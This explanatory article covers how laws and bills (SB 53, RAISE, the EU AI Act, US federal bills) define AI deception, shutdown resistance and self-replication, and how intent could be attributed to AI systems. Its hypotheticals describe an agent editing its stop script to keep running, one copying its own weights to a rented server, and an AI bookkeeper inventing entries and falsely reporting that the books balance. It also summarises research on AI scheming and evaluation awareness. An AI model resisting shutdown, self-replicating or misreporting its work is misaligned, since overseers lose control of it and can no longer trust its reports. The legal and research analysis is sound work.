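# Statutory definitions of AI deception, shutdown resistance and self-replication

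## Why are these three behaviours hard to define in law?

Statutory definitions of AI deception, shutdown resistance and self-replication describe things an AI system might do and attach legal consequences to them, usually a duty on the company that built or runs the system. Most date from 2025 and 2026. California and New York have enacted some, the European Union's AI Act covers some of the same behaviour, and several bills in the US Congress would add more. These behaviours are hard to define because the obvious words ("conceal", "sabotage", "knowingly") come from laws about people and refer partly to a state of mind. Whether an AI system has states of mind is an open question, and a regulator who must answer it before applying a definition may never be able to apply it.

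### Three behaviours and their look-alikes

Deception is the most familiar of these behaviours. Suppose an accountant gives an AI system a year of invoices to reconcile. The system fails to match forty of them, makes up entries so that the totals agree, and reports that the books balance. If it instead misreads a smudged 7 as a 1 and reports a wrong total, that is an ordinary wrong answer. In both cases, the accountant receives a false statement and relies on it.

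In one example of shutdown resistance, a company leaves an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer independently) working overnight, with a script that is set to stop it at six in the morning, but the agent edits the script and keeps running after six. A familiar, harmless version is a frozen program that keeps running after somebody clicks "close", until they pull the plug.

An AI system self-replicates when it brings about another running copy of itself. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. An agent that copies its own weights to a rented server and runs them there has replicated itself. A backup also copies the weights to a second machine, but it runs because an engineer scheduled it.

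If people had done these things, we would tell the cases apart by working out what they intended. A bookkeeper who makes up entries commits fraud, while one who misreads a digit makes a mistake, and much of the evidence in a fraud trial is about which of these happened. An AI system's actions are often logged in more detail than a bookkeeper's, but it is much less clear what the logs would have to contain to count as evidence of a purpose.

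### The parts of a definition

An invented rule about theatres shows how such clauses work: "A theatre manager who locks a fire exit during a performance, intending to keep people inside, and thereby traps a member of the audience, commits an offence, unless a fire officer ordered the exit closed."

The rule binds only theatre managers. Its *conduct element*, the act or omission that a legal rule describes, is locking a fire exit. Its *mental element*, the state of mind that the rule requires, is intending to keep people inside. "During a performance" is a circumstance, something that must be true at the time. The result is that a spectator is trapped, and the fire officer's order is an exception.

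AI statutes have most of the same parts. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "frontier developers". In the text that CounselStack reproduces, these are developers who have trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some incidents are reportable only if they result in death or bodily injury. Another type of reportable incident excludes behaviour that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. These texts commonly include such a *testing exemption*, a clause that excludes behaviour seen during evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Without it, a developer would trigger the law by testing for the problem.

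The mental element causes the difficulty. Lawyers usually rank mental states, and the theatre manager could turn the same key in the same lock in any of them.

A theatre manager who locks an exit during a matinee acts with *intention* if she wants to keep the audience in, for example until someone admits to stealing a purse. She acts with *knowledge* if she only wants to keep gatecrashers out but is practically certain that the audience will be unable to leave that way. She acts *recklessly* if she realises there may well be a matinee on and locks the door without checking. She acts *negligently* if the matinee never crosses her mind, though any reasonable manager would have looked at the schedule. Under *strict liability* the rule requires no mental element, so she is liable even if she checked the schedule, where a colleague had wrongly marked the afternoon as empty, and knocked and heard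 nothing.

The audience is equally trapped in all five cases, but a prosecutor has to prove more about the manager in some than in others. In the first three, the prosecutor has to prove what she wanted, knew or suspected. Negligence depends on how she compares with an imaginary competent manager, so her actual thoughts matter much less, and under strict liability they don't matter at all.

All the texts compared here place duties on developers and operators, so the machine's behaviour is a fact that someone has to prove. Where a duty depends on the company's mental state, the usual legal tests apply. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on oversight of the most advanced models, would forbid a developer to "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement in the report it publishes about a new model. The bill excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable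 in the circumstances. Its deadline for reporting an incident runs from the moment the developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, so a company that has those facts cannot delay the deadline by avoiding the conclusion.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep a means of shutting down their systems. Its deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the company "becomes aware" of it, so a company that avoids looking for incidents could argue a little more easily that the deadline had not started. The Act sets no general mental-state requirement for civil penalties. Culpability and good faith affect the size of the fine, but a company can escape liability for a minor violation by correcting it within 30 days of discovering it.

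Proving a company's state of mind is a familiar task, because its employees' emails can serve as evidence. The new difficulty arises when a law applies a mental term to the model itself. One kind of incident in the AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, is an AI system concealing its own "intention".

### Prohibitions and reporting triggers

A definition has no legal effect until another clause gives it a consequence. A *prohibition* outlaws conduct, or outlaws building or running a system that shows it. A *reporting trigger* is a definition whose only consequence is that a developer must report the event to an authority. How precise a definition must be depends heavily on which of these it serves.

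The FRONTIER Act is a bill that would require developers to report "loss of control", but its list of definitions does not include the term. An engineer might find that a model kept running for an hour after its stop command and be unable to tell whether this was loss of control or a hung process. She could report it without settling the question. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a report under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act needs the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The FRONTIER Act would require much the same information. If the cause turned out to be a hung process, the vague term would have led the developer to spend an afternoon on an unnecessary report and an official to read it.

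The phrase's ambiguity is a minor problem. A developer who reads it narrowly and doesn't report an incident could owe up to $1 million per violation under the FRONTIER Act, and each further day counts as another violation. Developers who read it broadly to be safe could overwhelm the authority with reports of hung processes.

An equally loose phrase appears in a proposed criminal offence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, proposes that no one may develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who violate the bill's prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence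 precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Taken at face value, that last criterion is very broad, because a system that can bluff at poker or write dialogue for a con man has some capacity to deceive humans.

Under a vague criminal statute, a developer has to guess in advance where a prosecutor would draw the line, because she cannot just file a report and carry on. A careful developer will drop products that would have harmed nobody. Vagueness can also help the guilty, because American courts may resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and can strike down a statute so vague that ordinary people have to guess at its meaning.

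Not every definition fits one of these two categories. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company must report an incident within 15 days. Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred, the Secretary may also order the company to take proportionate action, up to shutting the system down. Defying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company may ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. A loose phrase in the definition of an incident can therefore force a company to take a product off the market, not just to file an unnecessary report.

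The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) defines "scheming behavior" and "loss-of-control scenario" broadly, but a developer would not break any rule merely because its system fitted one of these definitions, and would not have to report that it did. The definitions set out what a testing programme in the Department of Energy should look for, and broad wording is arguably an advantage when setting a research agenda. The bill's penalties, at least $1 million a day, are for staying out of the programme or deploying an advanced system while staying out.

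### Loopholes, overbreadth and three tests

A *loophole* is harmful conduct that the wording fails to cover. *Overbreadth* is harmless conduct that the wording does cover. (American constitutional lawyers use the second word for a doctrine about free speech, which is a separate matter.)

The theatre rule does not cover a manager who stacks scenery against the fire exit, because the exit is not locked. Changing "locks" to "obstructs" would cover that manager, but the word also describes one who stands in the doorway for a minute to greet latecomers. The greeter still does not break the rule, because it requires an intention to keep people inside. In ordinary law, a main function of mental elements is to let legislators describe conduct broadly and still exclude the innocent.

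If the actor is a machine and nobody can agree on what it intends, a definition may not be able to rely on intent to exclude harmless conduct, and its other parts have to do so instead. These tend to exclude too much or too little. Under SB 53, in CounselStack's text, the unauthorised copying of a model's weights counts as an incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. A thief who takes the weights and hurts no one falls outside that clause. The FRONTIER Act has a nearly identical clause without the injury condition, and it would cover an employee who opens a weights file without permission and closes it again.

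A law can also miss these behaviours because of which companies it covers. The AI Kill Switch Act defines a covered company as one that, among other things, makes the technology available to third parties. On a strict reading, the bill does not cover a model that its developer runs only in-house, however the model behaves, unless the Secretary uses the power to revise that definition by rule.

Three questions apply to every wording: does it require a finding about the machine's mind, what harmful conduct does it miss, and what harmless conduct does it wrongly cover? A wording that does well on one of these tests tends to do badly on another. A ban on "any false output" requires no finding about the system's mind, but it covers every mistake. Limiting the ban to "output that the system knows to be false" excludes mistakes but requires a finding about what the system knows. Most of the drafting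 choices in the current texts are attempts at a tolerable compromise between these two wordings.

### The main texts and their status

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (New York Law Journal, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026).

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act twice. She first signed it on 19 December 2025, as Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP. Her condition was that legislators amend it at once, which is known in New York as a chapter amendment. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. No developer owes a report under the Act until 1 January 2027.

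The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans certain manipulative AI practices and requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, reached the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that this was only days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving its own systems. Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, also on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that a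 month later one congressman was still pressing for a September markup, the committee session at which members amend and vote on a bill. The Sanders and Casar bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September.

On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which tracks selected bills, listed one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers sexual images published without consent. There is no sign that any of the four federal texts in the table had become law by early December.

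| Text | Date | Status, December 2026 | Prohibits or requires reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 | Requires reporting |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | Law, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Requires reporting |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Law, applying in stages | Both |
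| S. 2938 | Introduced 29 September 2025 | Bill | Neither; requires federal testing |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Bill | Requires reporting; allows shutdown orders |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Bill | Requires reporting |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unveiled 23 September 2026 | Bill | Prohibits |

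## Can a statute say that an AI system knows or intends something?

A legislature can write "the system knowingly concealed" into a statute, but it is unclear whether anyone could prove it. A drafter who doubts it has four other ways to write the clause. Below are all five versions of an invented clause about the agent that edited the script scheduled to stop it at 6 a.m.

| Option | Invented wording |
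|---|---|
| Attribute the mental state to the machine | "The system knowingly prevented its own shutdown." |
| Look for it in the developer or operator | "The developer released the system intending it to prevent its own shutdown." |
| Use an objective standard | "A reasonable developer would have foreseen that the system would prevent its own shutdown, and would have guarded against it." |
| Define intent functionally | "The system prevented its own shutdown by an act it would not have taken if it had been going to keep running anyway." |
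| Drop the mental element | "An act of the system made its shutdown less likely." |

### Attributing the mental state to the machine

A statute that refers to what an AI system knows or intends has the advantage of picking out the conduct that worries people. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to become increasingly capable of acts that would be illegal if a human performed them. Many of those offences, including fraud, have a mental element such as knowledge or intent.

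The wording also doesn't require anyone to treat the machine as a person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal doctrine. The law firm Jones Walker explains that Gervais and Nay separate status (whether something is a legal person) from attribution (how the law assigns intent and responsibility), and that in their view attribution "can operate without status". Courts already find that companies knew things, although a company has no mind.

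The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that nonhuman legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to the modern corporation, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. When a court finds that a carmaker knew its brakes were faulty, it is usually because one of its engineers knew. If an AI agent edits a script on its own, there may be no person who knew about the edit.

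Some state legislators want to prevent the law from attributing mental states to AI systems at all. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, a 2026 bill, would have declared AI systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes under state law. It would have barred anyone from considering them to possess "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings", and they could not have borne fault. Ohio's HB 469 has a nearly identical line, which Signal Ohio quotes. The sponsors mainly want to stop people from using AI as an excuse. Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes the Ohio bill as, in effect, an attempt to outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence.

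None of these bills has become law. Missouri House committees approved the two House versions by votes of 10–0 in February, according to BillTrack50, and 9–0 in March, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Both died when the legislature adjourned in May, the legal reference site Ungovr reports. The state Senate passed a related bill, SB 1012, on 6 May. Six days later a House committee voted "Do Not Pass", as the bill tracker FastDemocracy records in *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*. An earlier draft of SB 1012, the Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012*, had contained an act of almost the same name. Ohio's bill has stalled in committee. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and the bill will lapse with the 2025–2026 session unless both chambers pass it first.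 A Kentucky representative announced a similar proposal in September, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

If Missouri had passed its bill and then required developers to report any model that "knowingly" gives false information about its own actions, a developer could argue that it never has anything to report, because knowing requires consciousness and models have none under Missouri law.

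That argument would probably fail. The bill does not mention knowledge or intent, sentience usually means the capacity to feel, and courts are reluctant to read a statute so that it can never apply. The declaration would also have covered only state law, so it would not have changed the meaning of "intention" in the federal AI Kill Switch Act. Still, "similar traits of living beings" is open-ended enough for lawyers to dispute what it covers. The drafter of the reporting law could avoid the dispute by defining "knowingly" in terms that don't depend on consciousness.

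Scientists have a separate complaint about such words. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Admirers of the chimpanzee Washoe thought it significant that she signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing the signs.

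Summerfield and his co-authors, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see the same over-reading in papers about AI. One paper's title describes language models as "knowing" when someone is evaluating them. Its experiment showed that models can tell transcripts of evaluations from other transcripts better than chance. That is different from knowing that they are being evaluated themselves, just as a network can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Another paper uses forms of the word "pretending" 137 times. Summerfield and his co-authors argue that pretending requires keeping one's own identity alongside the assumed one, whereas a language model can take on any number of roles. They compare the model to an actor, whose willingness to attack rivals on stage tells us little about what he would do at home.

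Their complaint about experimental design matters more for shutdown laws. Researchers often tell a model both to complete a task at all costs and to shut itself down, then count any wavering as resistance. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible, and they allow that it may be reasonable to infer mental states from behaviour. They want clear hypotheses and control conditions, which a statute could also demand. The actor comparison is less useful in law than in psychology, because an actor who padlocks a real fire exit while in character has still trapped the audience. Their criticism is a reason to define "knowingly", because a judge would otherwise have to choose between the same interpretations with less training and without control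 conditions.

### Looking for it in the developer or operator

Texas has a law of this kind, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which has been in force since 1 January 2026 as part of the state's *Business and Commerce Code*. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims" to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also forbids doing so with the "sole intent" that the system infringe constitutional rights, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group than another, does not by itself prove intent to discriminate.

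Applying these rules doesn't require finding out anything about the machine's mind, and a developer who acted in good faith faces little risk of penalties. The state attorney general must give an accused company 60 days to fix the problem before suing. Penalties then run from $10,000 for a violation that the company could have cured to $200,000 for one that it couldn't, with daily fines if the violation continues. A company that discovers a violation through its own testing, including red-teaming, escapes liability. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, describe the prohibitions as covering "only a few intentional harms".

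But training can produce behaviour that nobody intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses a program that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters put it somewhere else, the program ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Its trainers had wanted it to collect the coin, but it had learned to run to the right, and during training the two behaviours looked identical.

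Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep conversations going, and the chatbot comes to encourage despair because despairing users type for longer. The company's emails show that it wanted long conversations. An attorney general could prove all of this and still lose under TRAIGA, because nobody intended the chatbot to encourage self-harm.

In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using software whose programmer, Mr Boonen, had set it to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each whenever the exchange had few or no other orders. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) puts that price at about 250 times the going rate. On 19 April 2017, a fault at Quoine left the exchange almost without orders. Quoine's system automatically closed the positions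 of some customers who were trading with borrowed money, and bought ether for them at Boonen's price. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that the customers had made a mistake and that B2C2 had known it.

No human at either company knew of the trades as they happened, so the court examined the state of mind of Boonen, who had programmed the software. It considered whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the price, and whether he had set out to profit from that. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and Quoine's argument failed. The court considered everything the programmer, or whoever was running the software, knew up to the moment of the contract, so a programmer who learns of a problem after writing the software and lets it run cannot rely on having been unaware of the problem earlier.

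The court limited this reasoning to "deterministic" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input and do only what the programmer programmed them to do. Boonen's software had both properties, but a trained model can have the first without the second. An engineer can set a language model to give the same answer to the same question every time, although nobody chose that answer. Repeatability alone is therefore not enough to trace an output to anyone's state of mind.

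The court's longer time window narrows the gap. A developer who learns on Monday that its agents edit their stop scripts, and leaves them running on Tuesday, has knowledge by Tuesday. Refusing to open the logs wouldn't protect the developer, because the court treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge. But still no one is guilty for Monday's incident, and even Tuesday's might fall outside a statute like TRAIGA, because knowing that a system does something is different from intending it.

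### Using an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that today's AI programs do not have intentions the way humans do. If liability depends on intention, a company could avoid liability by replacing an employee with a program. They propose treating programs as agents that act on behalf of people and create risks, and holding those people to standards that don't depend on anyone's state of mind.

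They describe two ways to do this. The law can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can measure conduct against an imagined reasonable person. Where a rule would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness in a human actor, the people who design, maintain and use an AI program would instead have to act reasonably.

Ayres and Balkin use defamation as one example. Somebody asks a language model to list a man's crimes, and it produces invented ones with dates. In the United States, a public figure must normally prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think this test makes no sense for a model, which they compare to a badly designed product. The designers would be liable if they had been careless in choosing training data, filtering output, testing or updating. The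 ordinary rules of defamation would still mostly apply to a person who publishes the invented list, because a person has a state of mind.

Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires an actual state of mind. The Supreme Court requires one in prosecutions for online threats because people who fear punishment for an honest misjudgement censor themselves. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. Its developers might still be afraid of liability, however, and a cautious company may make a model refuse many harmless requests. Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests would not justify a subjective standard either, because American law generally protects speech to the same degree whether the reason is the speaker's rights or the listener's. Their reply is constitutional, but the problem is partly commercial, so a better reply is that a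 test of reasonable care already takes into account the burden of a precaution.

The presumption of intent is riskier than the duty of care. Models are known to misread figures sometimes, so when the AI bookkeeper took a smudged 7 for a 1, it was foreseeable that the accountant would be misled. On a literal reading of the presumption, the bookkeeper intended to deceive her. The legal restatement that Ayres and Balkin cite is narrower, and treats consequences as intended only if the actor knows they are certain or substantially certain. A drafter who adopts the presumption should include that limit too, although it reintroduces the word "knows".

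Developers will also argue that they could not have foreseen a harm because the exact chain of events was new. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, rejects this argument because it misplaces responsibility. Developers can usually be reasonably expected to foresee the kind of event, rather than its exact details. For example, a developer that gives an agent permission to edit scripts could have guessed that the agent might edit a particular script, even if it did not guess when.

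It remains hard to say what a reasonable developer does. Ashton observes that people are good at judging what other people ought to know but probably lose this skill when they consider algorithms, so a court would depend on experts. Missouri's failed bill used the federal government's voluntary AI risk management framework as the standard. A company that followed it would have shown "proper oversight" and escaped punitive damages for negligence. This is easy to check, but the standard is then only as good as the framework, which was not written as a set of rules about agents and their stop scripts.

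### Defining intent by behaviour

A *functional definition of intent* reads intent off how behaviour changes with circumstances and makes no claim about inner experience. Courts do something similar with people already, because they cannot look inside a defendant's head. Ashton turns the criminal law's concepts into conditions that a court could check for an algorithm. An agent directly intends a result if four of them hold:

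1. *Free agency.* It could have acted otherwise. Our agent could have left the script alone.
2. *Knowledge.* It could observe or infer the result. It could check the clock and see that it was still running.
3. *Foreseeable causality.* By its own estimate, the act could bring the result about.
4. *Aim.* Either it aimed at the result, or it had alternatives that, by its own estimate, were less likely to cause it.

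Three further definitions build on this one. Under one of them, means-end intent, an agent that intends a result also intends the steps needed to reach it. If it intended to finish the invoices by eight, and had to keep running past six to do so, it intended to keep running past six.

Oblique intent covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain. Ashton's example is a man who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to claim the insurance. The bomb may well not go off, so the passengers' deaths are not almost certain when he plants it. But he intends the plane to explode, and the deaths are almost certain if it does, so he obliquely intends them. This holds even if the police have secretly sold him a fake, because oblique intent depends on his own estimate of the odds.

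An agent has ulterior intent if it is committed to an act should some future situation arise, and would then intend the result. A model with fixed weights may be committed in this sense to everything it would ever do. Ashton concedes that under the English law of attempts, such a model might be committing a crime from the day somebody deploys it.

The second half of the aim condition is very broad. Ashton defends it with the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head, where no court would need a confession to find intent. But an agent would also meet all four conditions if it deleted old scripts only to free disk space, foresaw that the stop script might be among them, and could have deleted something else. It would then count as having directly intended to escape its shutdown.

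Ward and colleagues avoid this result by looking at why the agent acts. On their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other act would be just as good for the agent, were that act also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother, so she intends the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, which also destroys Alice's car. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

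In simplified form, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_{\pi}}]$$

π is the policy (the rule for choosing acts) that the agent followed, π̂ is one it could have followed, and U is utility, a score for how well things turn out by the agent's own standards. The subscript on the right means that the outcome Y is fixed at whatever π would have made it. The left side is the utility the agent expected from π, and the right side is the utility it would have expected from π̂ with Y fixed in this way. A further condition keeps Y as small as possible, so that it includes the real reason for the agent's choice but not irrelevant side effects.

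Suppose finishing the invoices is worth 10 to the agent and the effort of editing the script reduces that by 1. Editing yields 9, while leaving the script alone yields 0 because the agent stops at six with the work undone. If the agent were going to run past six anyway, leaving the script alone would yield 10, so it would not edit the script. It therefore intended to keep running. For the agent that wanted disk space, suppose deleting the script is worth 3 and running past six is worth nothing. Leaving the script alone would yield 0 even if this agent were sure to keep running, so it would still delete the script. It therefore did not intend to escape its shutdown.

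The paper gives the example of a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. The resistance counts as intended because it is a necessary step towards getting the coffee. This way of defining intent is useful for a shutdown law because a prosecutor would not have to show that a machine valued its own survival.

Nobody can read a model's utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that relies only on behaviour. Under this version, an agent intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what is best by its own standards, however its surroundings change, and changes its behaviour only when it strictly gains by doing so. They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4 with a user who might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin.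 The model told the user to call for emergency help, but when the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Because its advice changed once help was coming, the model counts under this test as having intended to get the user medical help.

### A worked example

To apply this test to the overnight agent, an expert would restore the computer to its state just before the edit and run the agent many times, changing one thing in each batch of runs. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

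| Change made before the run | Runs in which the agent edits the script, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| The operator has cancelled the six o'clock stop | 4 |
| A log file has a different name | 60 |
| Another system will finish the invoices before six | 5 |

The agent almost always leaves the script alone when it is going to keep running anyway, so avoiding the stop was a reason for the edit. The renamed log file is a control, and it shows that the agent does not react this way to every small change. The last row suggests that the agent avoided the stop in order to get the invoices, since it has no use for the extra hours once it has them. If the second row had shown 59, another explanation would be more likely, such as that the agent was reformatting every script in the folder.

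This is better evidence than most fraud trials have, because a court cannot rerun a bookkeeper's decision to see what he would have done if the books had already balanced. To get this evidence, the court would need the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools, and a full record up to the moment of the edit. Developers hold all of this material themselves, and they often replace models. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, an advocacy group's model bill written for a different purpose, offers a remedy. It would require developers to keep logs and test results for six years, and would let a court draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

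The court would also need evidence that each change altered only what it was meant to. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make a bomb. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have alerted the model to what it was translating, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. A defence expert could say the same of nearly any change made in words. The agent might also behave differently in the reruns because it treats them as a test. Summerfield and colleagues object to saying that models "know" they are in an evaluation, but they accept that models can recognise one.

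Even with a perfect experiment, the definition would have problems. The behavioural version covers anything that adapts. By that definition, a thermostat intends to warm the room because it stops heating when the room is already warm, and a program that restarts a crashed server intends to keep the server running. The drafter would have to exclude such things separately, for example by covering only unauthorised interference. The definition also misses harm that an agent could foresee but did not seek. An agent that wipes a disk for another purpose, certain that the stop script is on it, does not count as intending to escape its shutdown. In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton warns that unacceptable outcomes can count as unintended side effects under a narrow account of intent, and proposes adding oblique intent to definitions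 of this type.

### Dropping the mental element

An *effect-based wording* covers conduct based on what it causes or is likely to cause, regardless of intent. Parts of consumer law already work this way. The Future of Life Institute's model bill applies this approach to the most capable AI models by treating them as products. If a model's output caused harm, it would not matter whether anyone foresaw that output, and the developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or possessed "intelligence, understanding, or intent".

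The sponsors of the non-sentience bills also want to stop companies blaming the machine, but the model bill does this with less effect on other laws. Missouri's bill would have denied, for every purpose of state law, that AI systems have certain mental traits. The model bill only makes such traits irrelevant in lawsuits brought under it, so another statute could still use the word "intent" and define it.

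To recover damages from a developer under the model bill, an injured person must show that the model was defective. The court would consider, among other things, whether a human could have understood, directed and overruled the model in time to prevent the harm. An off switch that works in a demonstration but is impractical in real conditions would not clear the developer. This design test covers both the agent that edits its stop script and the agent that hangs, a difference that hardly matters to an injured customer.

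That difference matters a great deal in a ban, because some conduct is wrongful only because of its purpose. Ashton gives the example of spoofing, which is placing market orders with the intention of cancelling them to mislead other traders. Cancelling an order is ordinary, so a ban that left out the intention would also cover a lot of legitimate trading. Wording that depends on harm, on the other hand, misses failed attempts. If an engineer notices the edited script at five to six and restores it, nobody is hurt and there is nothing to sue over, but a regulator would still want to hear about the incident. The drafter can deal with that by choosing an earlier effect, such as "made its shutdown less likely", which covers the edit from the moment the agent makes it.

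### Matching the option to the consequence

An early effect of that kind is the best basis for a reporting trigger. An engineer can establish within a day that a stop command failed because of the agent's edit. She could not run hundreds of controlled trials and settle the arguments about them within the 15 days that the AI Kill Switch Act would allow, so the functional test belongs in a follow-up report. A trigger that requires the system to have acted "knowingly" is worse than a vague one, because it gives a developer a respectable reason not to report. Objective standards in a trigger should apply to the person reporting, as the FRONTIER Act's "reasonable belief" does.

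What a prohibition should require depends on the penalty. If the penalty is prison, the drafter should require intent or knowledge in a human being, and count what that person learned up to the moment of the harm, as the Singapore court did. This leaves some first incidents unpunished, which seems right when nobody foresaw them. Civil fines can be based on a failure to take reasonable care, and compensation on a defect in the product.

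The functional definition is most useful in a civil ban on running systems that prevent their own shutdown. A trial leaves time for experiments, and under the definition an operator would not be liable if an agent deleted the stop script by accident. The drafter should add oblique intent. Otherwise, the operator would also not be liable if the agent predicted with certainty that its actions would delete the script but did not aim to delete it.

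## Should deceiving the public be defined by knowledge or by effect?

Laws against deceiving customers, voters and investors long predate chatbots, and legislatures have written them in two ways. Some apply only to a person who meant to mislead, while others apply to anything likely to mislead, regardless of intent. Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer that a ticket is refundable, she buys it, and the airline refuses the refund. Her lawyer would have to show that someone meant to mislead her under the first kind of law, but only that a reasonable customer would have believed the chatbot under the second.

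### Two pairs of laws

California has had a law about bots that pose as people since 2018. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity", but only when the purpose is also "knowingly deceiving" that person about the content of the communication in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable.

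Maine chose an effect-based wording. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) forbids using a chatbot in trade in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into believing it is human, unless the consumer gets clear notice that it isn't.

Suppose a shop calls its chatbot Katie, gives it a photograph of a woman, and sets it up to give accurate advice about mattresses. A customer buys one, believing that Katie is a person. The shop probably hasn't broken California's law, because it meant to mislead him about Katie but not about the mattresses. It has broken Maine's, and would have done so even if the name and photograph had come with the software and nobody at the shop had thought about them. California's law also covers a bot that poses as a neighbour and lies about a ballot measure, but Maine's doesn't, because it applies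 only to trade.

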